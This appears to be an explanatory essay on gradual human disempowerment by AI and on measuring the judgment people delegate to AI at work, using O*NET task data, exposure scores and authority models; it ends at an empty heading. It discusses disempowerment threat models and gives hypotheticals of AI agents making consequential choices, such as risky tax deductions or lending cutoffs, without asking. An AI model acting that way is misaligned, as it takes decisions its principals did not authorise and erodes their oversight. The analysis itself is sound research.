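# Measuring gradual human disempowerment through the judgment people delegate to AI at work

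## What is gradual disempowerment, and why look for it in work tasks?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a contrast to the abrupt takeover more often discussed in AI safety, in which a powerful system seizes control. In their account, firms, governments and consumers hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and after enough of these decisions people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

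In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) names a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a precursor to the idea. In that essay, humanity goes "out with a whimper" because human reasoning can no longer compete with AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the 2025 paper under the title *Position*, and in October 2026 CBS News presented the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

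A loss this slow is hard to see while it is happening, so people who worry about it want an indicator. Labour economists already have a lot of data on which job tasks AI can do, and a growing amount on which tasks it is actually used for. These data may also show how much say people are losing, but that depends on what the argument about gradual disempowerment claims.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments now broadly produce outcomes that people want, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People influence these outcomes deliberately when they vote and choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its population loses the taxes, soldiers and clerks it needs. This second source of influence is easy to overlook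 because no large society has ever had to do without it.

Political scientists, for example, call a government a "rentier state" if it lives off oil or other natural resources and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Such governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Highly automated production could put any government in a similar position. States also depend on human discretion. No law settles every case, so police officers, judges and officials use their own judgment about what is reasonable, and they occasionally delay or refuse an order they find indefensible. If AI takes over their work, that check disappears unless someone deliberately builds it back in.

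The next step in the argument is that AI weakens both sources of influence by replacing human labour and thinking. People lose their implicit influence because institutions no longer need them to take part. They also lose some of their deliberate influence, because consumers without wages have less to spend and a government that can do without its citizens' cooperation has less reason to heed their votes. Institutions may then drift away from what people want, and existing bad incentives make the drift worse. For instance, a media company that profits from compulsive viewing could use AI to pursue that profit far more effectively than its human staff did.

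Drift in one domain then adds to drift in the others. Firms that grow rich on automation can buy influence over regulation, and friendlier regulation makes them richer. Cultural change alters what people buy and how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that, even if no AI system seeks power, this process could end in an effectively irreversible state in which people can neither command resources nor influence outcomes. They class that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

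The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, in culture and the state as well as in the economy. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than today, but their share of influence shrinks as the economy grows and fewer of its decisions depend on what they want. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure even basic needs, because the systems around them no longer have any incentive to provide for them and may outbid them for land and energy. Statistics on income, consumption and health would register absolute disempowerment, but they could look excellent throughout relative disempowerment. An early indicator therefore has to track who makes decisions, which is much harder to observe than how well people live.

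### Where critics disagree

The most detailed criticism comes from Davidson (2025), in the self-described rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but argues that people would still own the capital, so the income from automated production would flow to human owners, and capable AI could invest it for them. Owners with money would also dominate demand for culture, whether humans or AI produced it. Davidson expects these dynamics to concentrate power severely in a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. Davidson argues that the gradual disempowerment paper never explains how this small group would lose power too, since its members could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though engineers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI,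 are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument answer that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so owners who no longer work would depend more than ever on a state whose drift is in question. They add that culture shapes what consumers want. These replies suggest that the owners' position is less secure than Davidson allows, but they don't establish that everyone loses.

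On both accounts, most people lose the influence they used to hold through their work. Data on that work might show this loss, but would not show whether the influence had gone to AI systems or to the few people who own and direct them.

Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a harm, because people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and well-aligned AI might decide better and leave people with more effective control over their situation. Older research supports a modest version of this point. Collins notes that studies since Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* have shown statistical prediction outperforming human judgement in some domains. Collins argues that society should capture those benefits, but also fears where competition between companies and states could take this reliance on prediction. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions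 of gradual disempowerment* questions a different part of the disempowerment argument, the assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. If that assumption is wrong, everything built on it needs to be re-examined. An indicator that took today's level of human influence as healthy would have the same problem.

Davidson suggests putting off much of the work on gradual disempowerment, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the decreases in human control will be subtle, and that people might not detect them until they have already ceded authority. Waiting is reasonable only if someone is reliably measuring those decreases, so even readers who agree with Davidson have a reason to want a working measure.

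### What the paper asks people to measure

Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics of human influence in each domain. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of gross domestic product and the degree of human control over important economic decisions. For the state, they want to track AI's role in legal processes and policymaking. They leave the method open, and statistical offices have no existing figures for any of these measures. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, with no separate line for AI. Nobody counts important economic decisions or records whether people or AI made them.

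The paper also leaves demanding research questions to others. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper on military AI, restates them, researchers need to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence, find the thresholds beyond which the damage becomes critical, and measure whether interventions work. The 2026 paper says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, but suggests that longitudinal studies, which follow the same thing over many years, might detect the process before its worst effects arrive.

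The biggest problem for any metric built on AI adoption is telling augmentation from displacement. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of everyone using AI to write all of their code. This would not necessarily mean they had lost power in any important sense, and many people would say the AI was doing a great deal of valuable work for them. The post argues that any adoption figure is unlikely to track disempowerment cleanly by itself, and recommends adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI in a given way.

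Disempowerment can affect individual users or society as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how conversations with an AI model can undermine individual users' autonomy, and treats the societal process as more permanent, structural and pervasive. It also describes how the first could lead to the second. Teams of people and AI might produce work whose values differ systematically from those in work people would have produced alone. If these teams won in the market because they were faster or more capable, economically and culturally important work could move away from human values even though a person took part in all of it. Counting the people still involved would not detect this change.

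### Tasks, occupations and AI agents

In labour statistics, an occupation is a category of jobs that involve much the same work, such as loan officer. A task is a unit of work within an occupation. The main American catalogue of both is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor and free to download. It covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements, usually one sentence each.

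O*NET's *Loan Officers* page lists thirty tasks for an occupation that had about 301,400 workers in 2024. The list has one entry for approving loans within specified limits and referring applications outside those limits to management, a task that can determine whether a family buys a house. It also has one entry for computing payment schedules, which is arithmetic.

O*NET's *Task Statements* file lists each task sentence with the occupation's code, a label marking the task as core or supplemental, the number of workers who supplied information, the date and the source. In an older release, for example, 87 workers answered for one group of university teachers, and the date is August 2019.

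This material attracts people who want an indicator of disempowerment for several reasons. It is public, so anyone can check or repeat a calculation. It covers paid jobs across the whole economy, though not the influence people hold outside work. The database also links its task statements to some 2,000 more general activities, so similar work in different occupations can be compared. For example, one activity listed for loan officers is "Authorize financial actions", which would also fit many other jobs. Economists have already scored the tasks for exposure, meaning how far AI could affect each one, usually judged by whether it could cut the time needed by at least half.

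O*NET also allows comparison over time because it archives every past release, but each quarterly update refreshes only part of the database. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release added new data from workers and occupational experts for 208 (23%) of the 912 occupations for which it holds such data. If a job's description is the same in two releases, the work may not have changed, or O*NET may not have collected new data about it.

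Job descriptions written for people also have to account for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent closes a company's monthly books at 80% of the quality of a human bookkeeper, and one human reviewer catches the remaining errors across fifty such agents. The employer then has little reason to move the bookkeepers to the remaining tasks. Each agent does the work from start to finish, including small decisions about how to classify an odd payment or whether to investigate a discrepancy, while the reviewer is nominally in charge of fifty sets of books.

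### From "AI does this task" to "people have less say"

Using task data to measure disempowerment means inferring that people have less say than before because AI can do a task or already does it. The loan officer example shows how many assumptions this inference requires.

If an AI system can assess an application and approve it within the limits as well as an officer can, the bank may still decide not to use it. If the bank does use it, an officer may read each file and overrule the system when it seems wrong, gaining an assistant and losing little. Or the officer may sign whatever the system recommends. Even then, someone has to set the limits. That falls under another task on O*NET's list, "Set credit policies, credit lines, procedures and standards," which loan officers share with senior managers. If people keep that task, the managers may end up controlling the bank's lending more tightly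 than they could when hundreds of officers each used their own discretion. Officers would have less say and managers more, and it is unclear whether humanity as a whole would have lost anything. The case for a real loss becomes much stronger if the bank also hands its credit policy to AI.

The wording of a task can hide the decision it involves. Roughly 166,800 Americans work as eligibility interviewers, handling applications for welfare, unemployment benefits and public housing. O*NET's *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs* lists as a single task compiling, recording and evaluating applicants' personal and financial data, checking that it is complete and accurate, and determining whether the applicant is eligible. A statistic showing that AI now does this task could mean either that software types up pay slips or that it decides who receives help.

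## When has a judgment been delegated, and when does that matter?

A consequential judgment is a choice that the rules or facts do not settle and that substantially affects people, money or institutions. Deciding who receives help can involve such a judgment, while typing up pay slips leaves the typist almost nothing to decide. To hold a consequential judgment, a person needs some discretion and the authority to make the choice final.

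Work often has some of these properties but not others. A payroll clerk who mistypes an account number can send a month's wages to a stranger, but has no discretion over which number to enter. A copywriter choosing between two slogans for a bakery has plenty of discretion, but little is at stake. A caseworker who recommends taking a child into care has discretion over a grave matter, but a judge makes the decision. If AI took over all of this work, a count of tasks would weight them equally. Only the caseworker's task involves a consequential judgment, and only to the extent that judges follow the recommendations.

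### Prediction and judgment

Economists use the word "judgment" more narrowly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into prediction, which estimates what situation the decision-maker is in, and judgment, which works out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. In their notation, someone chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. A prediction supplies a signal s, which changes the probabilities of the possible states to F(θ|s). The best action has the highest payoff u(x, θ), averaged over those probabilities. Textbook decision theory takes u as given, while Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to work it out, which takes time and effort.

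Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. The decision would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. Since it doesn't, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

Lending works the same way. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $18,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default risk of 10%, so it refuses an applicant whose risk is 15%. If the bank also counts refusing a borrower who would have repaid as a $2,000 loss, the break-even risk rises to about 18% and it approves the same applicant. An AI system that estimates the 15% risk has taken over the prediction, but whoever decided how large a loss to assign to a wrongful refusal made the judgment, perhaps years earlier and without meeting any applicant.

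In 2019, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed that only people could exercise judgment, because an AI had no way of working out what a person values. That assumption is now hard to defend, since anyone can ask a chatbot whether a risk is worth taking and get a reasoned answer. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they distinguish payoff judgment, which is knowing which action suits a given situation, from opportunity judgment, which is noticing that something could be improved. They treat generative AI as providing aspects of both. The distinction between prediction and judgment still helps describe what has passed to AI, but it no longer shows what will stay with people.

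Who exercises judgment also matters to the worry about influence, because Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, expect the distribution of judgment to increasingly determine the distribution of wealth and power as AI prediction advances.

### Execution and evaluation

Another way to divide work is by what the person contributes to the output. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) defines execution as producing a first version, such as a draft, a calculation or a piece of code, and evaluation as judging whether the result is correct and fit for use. Gan has also scored every O*NET task for how much execution it involves.

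Evaluation and consequential judgment overlap, but each can occur without the other. Checking a column of figures is evaluation that requires no such judgment, because arithmetic determines the answer. Drafting a report is execution, but it can involve consequential judgment because the drafter chooses what to leave out.

Gan's model assumes that some evaluation stays with people however capable AI becomes, because they cannot fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgment. But those people might not evaluate very much. In one of Gan's illustrations, software can check 20% of outputs and human reviewers have time for half of the rest, so 60% get checked. If AI then doubles the number of outputs and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40% without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

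### Formal and real authority

Someone can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Top executives, for example, often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project they prefer. An uninformed boss approves the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough to make this better than choosing blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the boss is informed 80% of the time and the subordinate 90%,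 that probability is 18%. If overwork means the boss is informed only 10% of the time, it rises to 81%, although the boss can still overrule any proposal.

The model also implies that a good adviser weakens the boss's reason to check. The boss's gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe, where α measures how well the adviser's favourite project serves the boss and e is the probability that the adviser is informed. With α at 0.9, an adviser who is informed half the time leaves the boss 55% of the full incentive to investigate, and one who is always informed leaves 10%. A knowledgeable AI system whose recommendations mostly serve its users would therefore tend to acquire real authority without anyone granting it. In the model, a boss with such an adviser also loses the least from this shift in authority.

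An adviser who chooses what the boss sees can gain real authority over a decision, even though the boss keeps formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes the same effect in research, where whoever selects the hypotheses and evidence can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Real authority is therefore the kind that matters for consequential judgment, but it is harder to observe than formal authority.

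### Two scales of who decides

Researchers have proposed scales for recording how people and AI share decisions. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) classifies tasks along eight dimensions, one of which is decision-making authority. It lists twenty types of authority. In ten of them, a person holds the decision rights and AI contributes, and in the other ten the roles are reversed. Each set of ten is ordered from the largest contribution to none. In the first types, the contributor supplies many options, a few or just one. In later types, the contributor approves the decision, can veto it or is only told about it, and in the last type the contributor has no part.

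Doshi and Moore list human approval, or "human in the loop", among the arrangements where AI holds the decision rights. This is probably the right default, but a striking one, because companies often present a human sign-off as proof that a person decides. The boundary between human and AI decisions is awkward, though. A loan officer who receives a single AI recommendation and then decides belongs on the human list, while one who approves the AI's decision belongs on the AI list, but someone watching them both click "approve" could not tell them apart. The scale also doesn't account for stakes, so choosing a font and refusing a mortgage can get the same score.

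Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) use a simpler, five-level Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. At H1 the AI agent handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. In a survey, the researchers asked workers "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete a task effectively.

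That question is about involvement, which is a poor guide to who decides. A governor might take ten seconds to grant or refuse a pardon after AI has prepared the whole file. The task would score near H1, although the governor made the only choice that mattered. When an AI system sets a delivery driver's route, speed and breaks, the driver is involved all day but decides very little. The Human Agency Scale is useful for designing tools, but its scores don't measure how much judgment people keep.

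### Which tasks workers want to hand over

The survey behind the Human Agency Scale is still one of the few sources on what workers themselves would delegate. Shao and colleagues started from O*NET's tasks, used a language model to select those that people can do on a computer, and dropped those that workers rarely do. Between January and May 2025, they recruited workers through two online platforms and LinkedIn. The workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. Then, for each of several tasks they had done themselves, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it for them completely. The final dataset covers 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. Another 52 people, all AI experts, rated what AI could do at the time.

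The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. When workers rated a task 3 or higher, the reason they chose most often was to free up time for more valuable work (69% of responses).

| Task | Average wish for automation (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Tax preparers: schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks: issue and record corrections to pay | 4.60 |
| Compliance officers: write to people about licensing decisions | 4.25 |
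| Computer research scientists: approve, prepare, monitor and adjust budgets | 4.17 |
| Editors: assign stories to writers | 1.80 |
| Accountants and auditors: examine records for accuracy and completeness | 1.75 |
| Graphic designers: key in information to create layouts | 1.67 |
| Travel clerks: trace customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

Most of the tasks workers were keenest to hand over are record-keeping and correspondence. The scientists' budgets are an exception, although that task combines approval with a lot of paperwork. Workers wanted to keep editorial choices and audits, but also keying in layouts and looking for suitcases, so reluctance to automate a task does not mean it involves judgment. The rankings are also uncertain, because the averages rest on at most about eight ratings per task, and differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings that remained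 after a statistical model accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes.

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted equal partnership on the Human Agency Scale. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on only 26.9%. The experts were judging the AI of early 2025, so the gap has probably widened since. The survey also included a question about how much each task involved "dealing with uncertainty or making high-stake decisions", which combines discretion and stakes in one rating. An index of judgment would need a separate question for each.

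### Five cases

**A radiologist signs a report that AI drafted.** Suppose the draft predicts a one-in-three chance that a mass in the liver is malignant, as in an example from Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 chapter. Someone, perhaps the physician who receives the report, still has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer. If the radiologist studies the scan and corrects the draft, they have delegated execution, but if they sign without looking, they have also delegated the diagnosis, and the physician may not know it.

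A loan officer who has to follow a score has no discretion left, and may have had none before AI arrived. The judgment is in choosing the cutoff, which is part of the bank's credit policy. As long as managers set the cutoff, AI has taken over only a prediction. A system that adjusts the cutoff to meet a profit target has taken over judgment too.

Two tax returns would count as the same task even if the taxpayers delegated different amounts of judgment to an AI agent. For an employee with one salary, the law settles nearly every line, so an agent that completes the whole return takes over almost no judgment. A self-employed person may have expenses that might or might not be deductible. Claiming them would lower the tax bill but risk a penalty. An agent that makes this choice without asking has exercised judgment on the taxpayer's behalf, and the taxpayer bears the consequences.

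**A manager sets the goal and lets agents choose the means.** The goal doesn't settle every choice the agents will face. A manager who asks for costs to fall by 5% may not have considered whether to drop a loyal supplier or make the product less durable. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) locates judgment in exactly those decisions whose objective nobody can write as code. The manager has kept some judgment about ends and handed over the rest, including choices they would have recognised as important if anyone had raised them.

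A programmer who has AI write all their code has delegated execution. If they still decide what the software should do, test it and reject what doesn't work, they have delegated very little judgment. But if the software assesses benefit claims and nobody has examined how it treats a missing document, the code may contain a consequential judgment that no person made.

### When handing work over increases control

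One objection is that adopting AI is not the same as being disempowered by it. People delegate to get more of what they want, and a programmer who no longer writes code by hand but still decides what to build can build things that used to take a whole team. On this view, a rising share of tasks done by AI could even measure growing human control.

The model in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* shows how this could happen. A worker improves a product in rounds, and in each round has a probability γ of noticing something worth improving. If each improvement brings a net benefit M, the process is worth γM/(1 − γ). This equals M for a worker who spots an opportunity half the time, and 9M for one who spots it nine times in ten. An AI tool raises M and lets the worker achieve more with less effort, and the gain is much larger for the worker with better judgment. Agrawal and colleagues also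 find that full automation, which requires someone to specify the judgment in advance, may become less likely as the tools improve.

The objection is correct about execution and often about prediction. It is weaker when AI also finds the opportunities or chooses between them, because the user then gets more output without directing it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* compares this to being given a remote control for the universe without being told what the buttons do. In its other example, a tool empowers an artist if it helps them realise a particular vision, but prompting a current image generator is more like picking favourites from a collection.

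People's choice to delegate does not prove that they gain by it. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have led to better ones. An employer may also gain control through an arrangement that takes control away from the staff.

### Can the person predict, contest, reverse and take back the decision?

Telling empowering delegation from the other kind requires looking at what the person can still do afterwards. Four abilities seem most useful.

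Prediction here means knowing roughly how the system will handle a new case. A manager who can say which applicants the system will refuse, and why, has some basis for deciding whether to keep using it. Prediction alone is not enough, since a borrower may know that the bank will refuse a loan but be unable to change the decision.

To contest a decision, people need a way to challenge it before someone who can change it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate a recommendation. People affected by a decision need something similar. A loan applicant who never learns why they were refused will struggle to contest the refusal, even if the loan officer has full access to the file. Approvers may also not use their powers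 in practice, and researchers can test this by planting errors.

Reversal means undoing a particular decision and its effects. A bank can approve a mortgage it wrongly refused, but the applicant may already have lost the house to another buyer. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* allows broad delegation of routine, reversible actions and suggests stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones.

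Taking a decision back means ending the delegation, so that people make such decisions from then on. This is the ability most closely tied to gradual disempowerment, and it can disappear while the other three remain. A bank might be able to overturn any single AI decision and yet have too few trained officers to handle a week's applications. Gan's model describes one way this could happen. If people learn to evaluate work by doing it themselves, then automating junior work reduces the supply of senior evaluators only years later, when the missing juniors would have become senior. This prediction has not been tested, but if it is right, the loss would begin long before anyone noticed a shortage.

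*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about the system accumulates, instead of fixing it in advance. This would help people take decisions back, provided they can still do the work when the system's authority shrinks. Someone also has to control the adjustment rule, and deciding what that rule should be is itself a consequential judgment.

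### How delegating to AI differs from delegating to staff

Human delegation often fails these tests too. Patients cannot predict what a surgeon will do, and a minister cannot contest every letter that officials draft. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies several concepts from human organisations to AI. The principal–agent problem arises when the person doing the work has different motives from the person who assigned it. Span of control is the limit on how much one manager can supervise. The authority gradient, a concept from aviation, is a difference in rank or experience that can keep a junior crew member from speaking up when it is large. With AI, it may be the person in charge who hesitates to question a system that is usually right.

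*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as tasks. A human subordinate can take on all of these. A bank can dismiss a loan officer who lends recklessly, and a court can punish one who commits fraud. Loan officers also have reputations to protect and neighbours who need loans. If AI takes over a loan officer's authority, someone else has to be accountable, perhaps a supervisor who never saw the loan file.

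The terms of delegation may also be harder to change. *Behavioural feasible set* reviews theories of ordinary delegation and finds that they all assume the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. A bank that rents an AI model may be able to revise only some of those boundaries, because the vendor trained the model. If hundreds of banks rent the same model, their lending may also share its quirks, whereas hundreds of loan officers would have made different mistakes.

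The comparison with human staff also shows that, to measure what AI has changed, an indicator needs to account for who had real authority over a decision before AI was introduced. A minister who signs every letter unread has already lost real authority over the letters to the officials who write them. If AI starts writing the letters, the minister's position hardly changes, but the officials no longer exercise their judgment. An indicator based only on who signs would miss this change, and one that counted every unread letter as a loss to AI would wrongly include the authority the minister had already lost to officials.

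## How do economists measure which tasks AI can affect?

Economists who study AI and jobs usually ask whether AI could do a task or speed it up. This is easier to determine than who has real authority over a decision, which requires a close look at a workplace. Economists can cover the whole economy using written job descriptions, scoring each item for what AI can do and then averaging the scores for each occupation.

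Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work for the O*NET programme. Sixteen used O*NET data. Eleven of the 19 started from tasks, four mainly from workers' knowledge, skills and abilities, and four from job advertisements.

### From routine tasks to patents and abilities

The approach goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at tasks that nobody can fully write down as rules. They measured non-routine analytical work by the level of mathematics an occupation requires, and non-routine managerial work by its responsibility for direction, control and planning. Both ratings came from the Dictionary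 of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor.

An indicator of disempowerment needs to track something close to responsibility for direction and control. But Autor, Levy and Murnane used this responsibility to identify work that computers would leave to people, so their measure couldn't show whether it had moved to a machine. Later studies mostly looked instead at what the technology could do.

In *The Future of Employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They labelled 70 of them by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to produce the estimates. They found that 47% of American employment was at high risk, treating each job as something a machine would either take over entirely or not affect.

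As Putka and colleagues describe it, Michael Webb's 2019 study extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and scored each O*NET task by how often similar pairs appeared in those titles. This method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but a patent for diagnosing disease isn't evidence that a hospital would let software make the diagnosis.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) had crowdworkers judge whether each of ten AI applications, such as speech recognition, was related to each of the 52 human abilities in O*NET. An occupation's score is the average for its abilities, weighted by how important and prevalent each ability is in that occupation. The researchers described themselves as "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor".

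### The 50% rule

Most recent studies either use the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) or compare their results with those scores. *GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if a third party, usually whoever receives the output, "would not notice or care about LLM assistance".

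Raters give each task one of four labels:

- E0: the model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot can halve the time by itself.
- E2: a chatbot can't do so by itself, but software built on top of it could.
- E3: halving the time would also require the ability to work with images.

The researchers merge E3 into E2 and then measure exposure in three ways. The narrowest measure, α, counts only E1 tasks. The broadest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. Their preferred measure, β, gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to invest in the extra software.

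Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret, and in their trial labelling it corresponded closely to whether software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. According to the human raters, the average occupation had an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. About 19% of American workers were in occupations with a β above 0.50.

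The raters judged models of the GPT-3.5 generation, which are now far out of date. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) notes that employment studies still used the 2023 scores in 2026, partly because the measurement was not designed to be repeated.

### How reliable are the raters?

The human raters were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O*NET's general activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations. GPT-4 separately rated every task paired with its occupation.

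The humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each applied the label to only about 15% of tasks. The published figures imply that, of the tasks the humans labelled E1, GPT-4 also gave that label to only about a third. Agreement was much further above chance on whether a task was exposed at all, at 82.1% compared with about 50%.

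Eloundou and colleagues noticed that humans and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck" on certain tasks, though they did not study the disagreements rigorously. These included tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as "making decisions". A rater who thinks a machine shouldn't decide something may label it differently from one who considers only speed. The scores are therefore probably least reliable for the tasks that matter most to an indicator of delegated judgment.

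Better human raters are hard to find because, as Putka and colleagues point out, someone who knows a job well may not know what AI can do, and an AI expert may not understand the job. Averaging many ratings removes individual quirks but not gaps in knowledge that all the raters share. Putka and colleagues prefer several language models, which can draw on both kinds of knowledge and rerate hundreds of occupations cheaply.

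*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) offers some support for using GPT to measure things. It reports that GPT was accurate across subjects on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already annotated. One example is rating how "pro innovation" a speech is, which people can judge by reading the speech. A task's exposure to AI is harder to check this way, because the annotators may not know the right answer.

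### From tasks to an occupation

Once every task has a score, researchers combine the scores into a weighted average for the occupation:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a is a task's exposure score, w is its weight, and the weights add up to one. Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O*NET labels core twice the weight of supplemental ones.

Suppose a loan officer had only four tasks. The labels, core or supplemental status, and frequencies in the table below are invented for illustration. Setting credit policy is the only supplemental task.

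| Task | Label | Score for β | Core tasks count double | Times a year | Weight by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet applicants and collect information | E0 | 0 | 28.6% | 780 | 59.8% |
| Compute payment schedules | E1 | 1 | 28.6% | 260 | 19.9% |
| Approve loans within set limits | E2 | 0.5 | 28.6% | 260 | 19.9% |
| Set credit policy | E0 | 0 | 14.3% | 4 | 0.3% |

If core tasks count double, loan officers have a β of 0.286 × 1 + 0.286 × 0.5, or about 0.43. Their strict count, α, is 0.29, and their generous count, ζ, is 0.57. A report that lists every occupation more than half exposed would therefore include loan officers under ζ but not under β, even though both measures use the same judgments about what AI can do.

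### How much should each task count?

Doubling the weight of core tasks only roughly reflects how people spend their time. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) instead use O*NET's survey, which asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the scale into times a year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 260 for daily tasks and 2,080 for those done hourly or more. They account for workers who never do the task, then divide each task's frequency by the total for the occupation.

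The last two columns of the table apply the same conversion to the invented loan officer. β falls from 0.43 to 0.30, because meeting applicants now carries most of the weight and setting credit policy carries almost none. Credit policy determines who can borrow from the bank at all, but if the bank handed all of it to AI and the task's score rose from 0 to 1, β would increase by only 0.003 with the frequency weights, compared with 0.14 with the core weights.

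O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every occurrence takes equally long, and acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. If each revision of the credit policy took 40 hours and every other task took one hour, the policy's share would rise to 11%. When Bouquet and Sheffi doubled the assumed duration of all non-routine tasks, their original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. This is reassuring for averages across the economy, but the test was not designed to detect errors in the share of a single rare task that takes a week.

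Better estimates of working time would still not measure how much is at stake in each task. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that farm labour contractors, who have seven tasks, spend about 13% of their working time recruiting and hiring workers and about 15% providing them with food, drinking water and sanitation. The shares are similar, but hiring determines who earns a wage and involves far more discretion.

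Across the 290 occupations in Bouquet and Sheffi's main analysis, the three largest tasks make up about 31% of the work on average. Results also depend on how tasks are weighted. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues label as needing extra software account for about 42% of work but 51% of pay, because they are concentrated in better-paid jobs. Weights based on O*NET's importance ratings or on core status are only moderately correlated with Bouquet and Sheffi's shares and can rank occupations differently.

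### Who counts as exposed?

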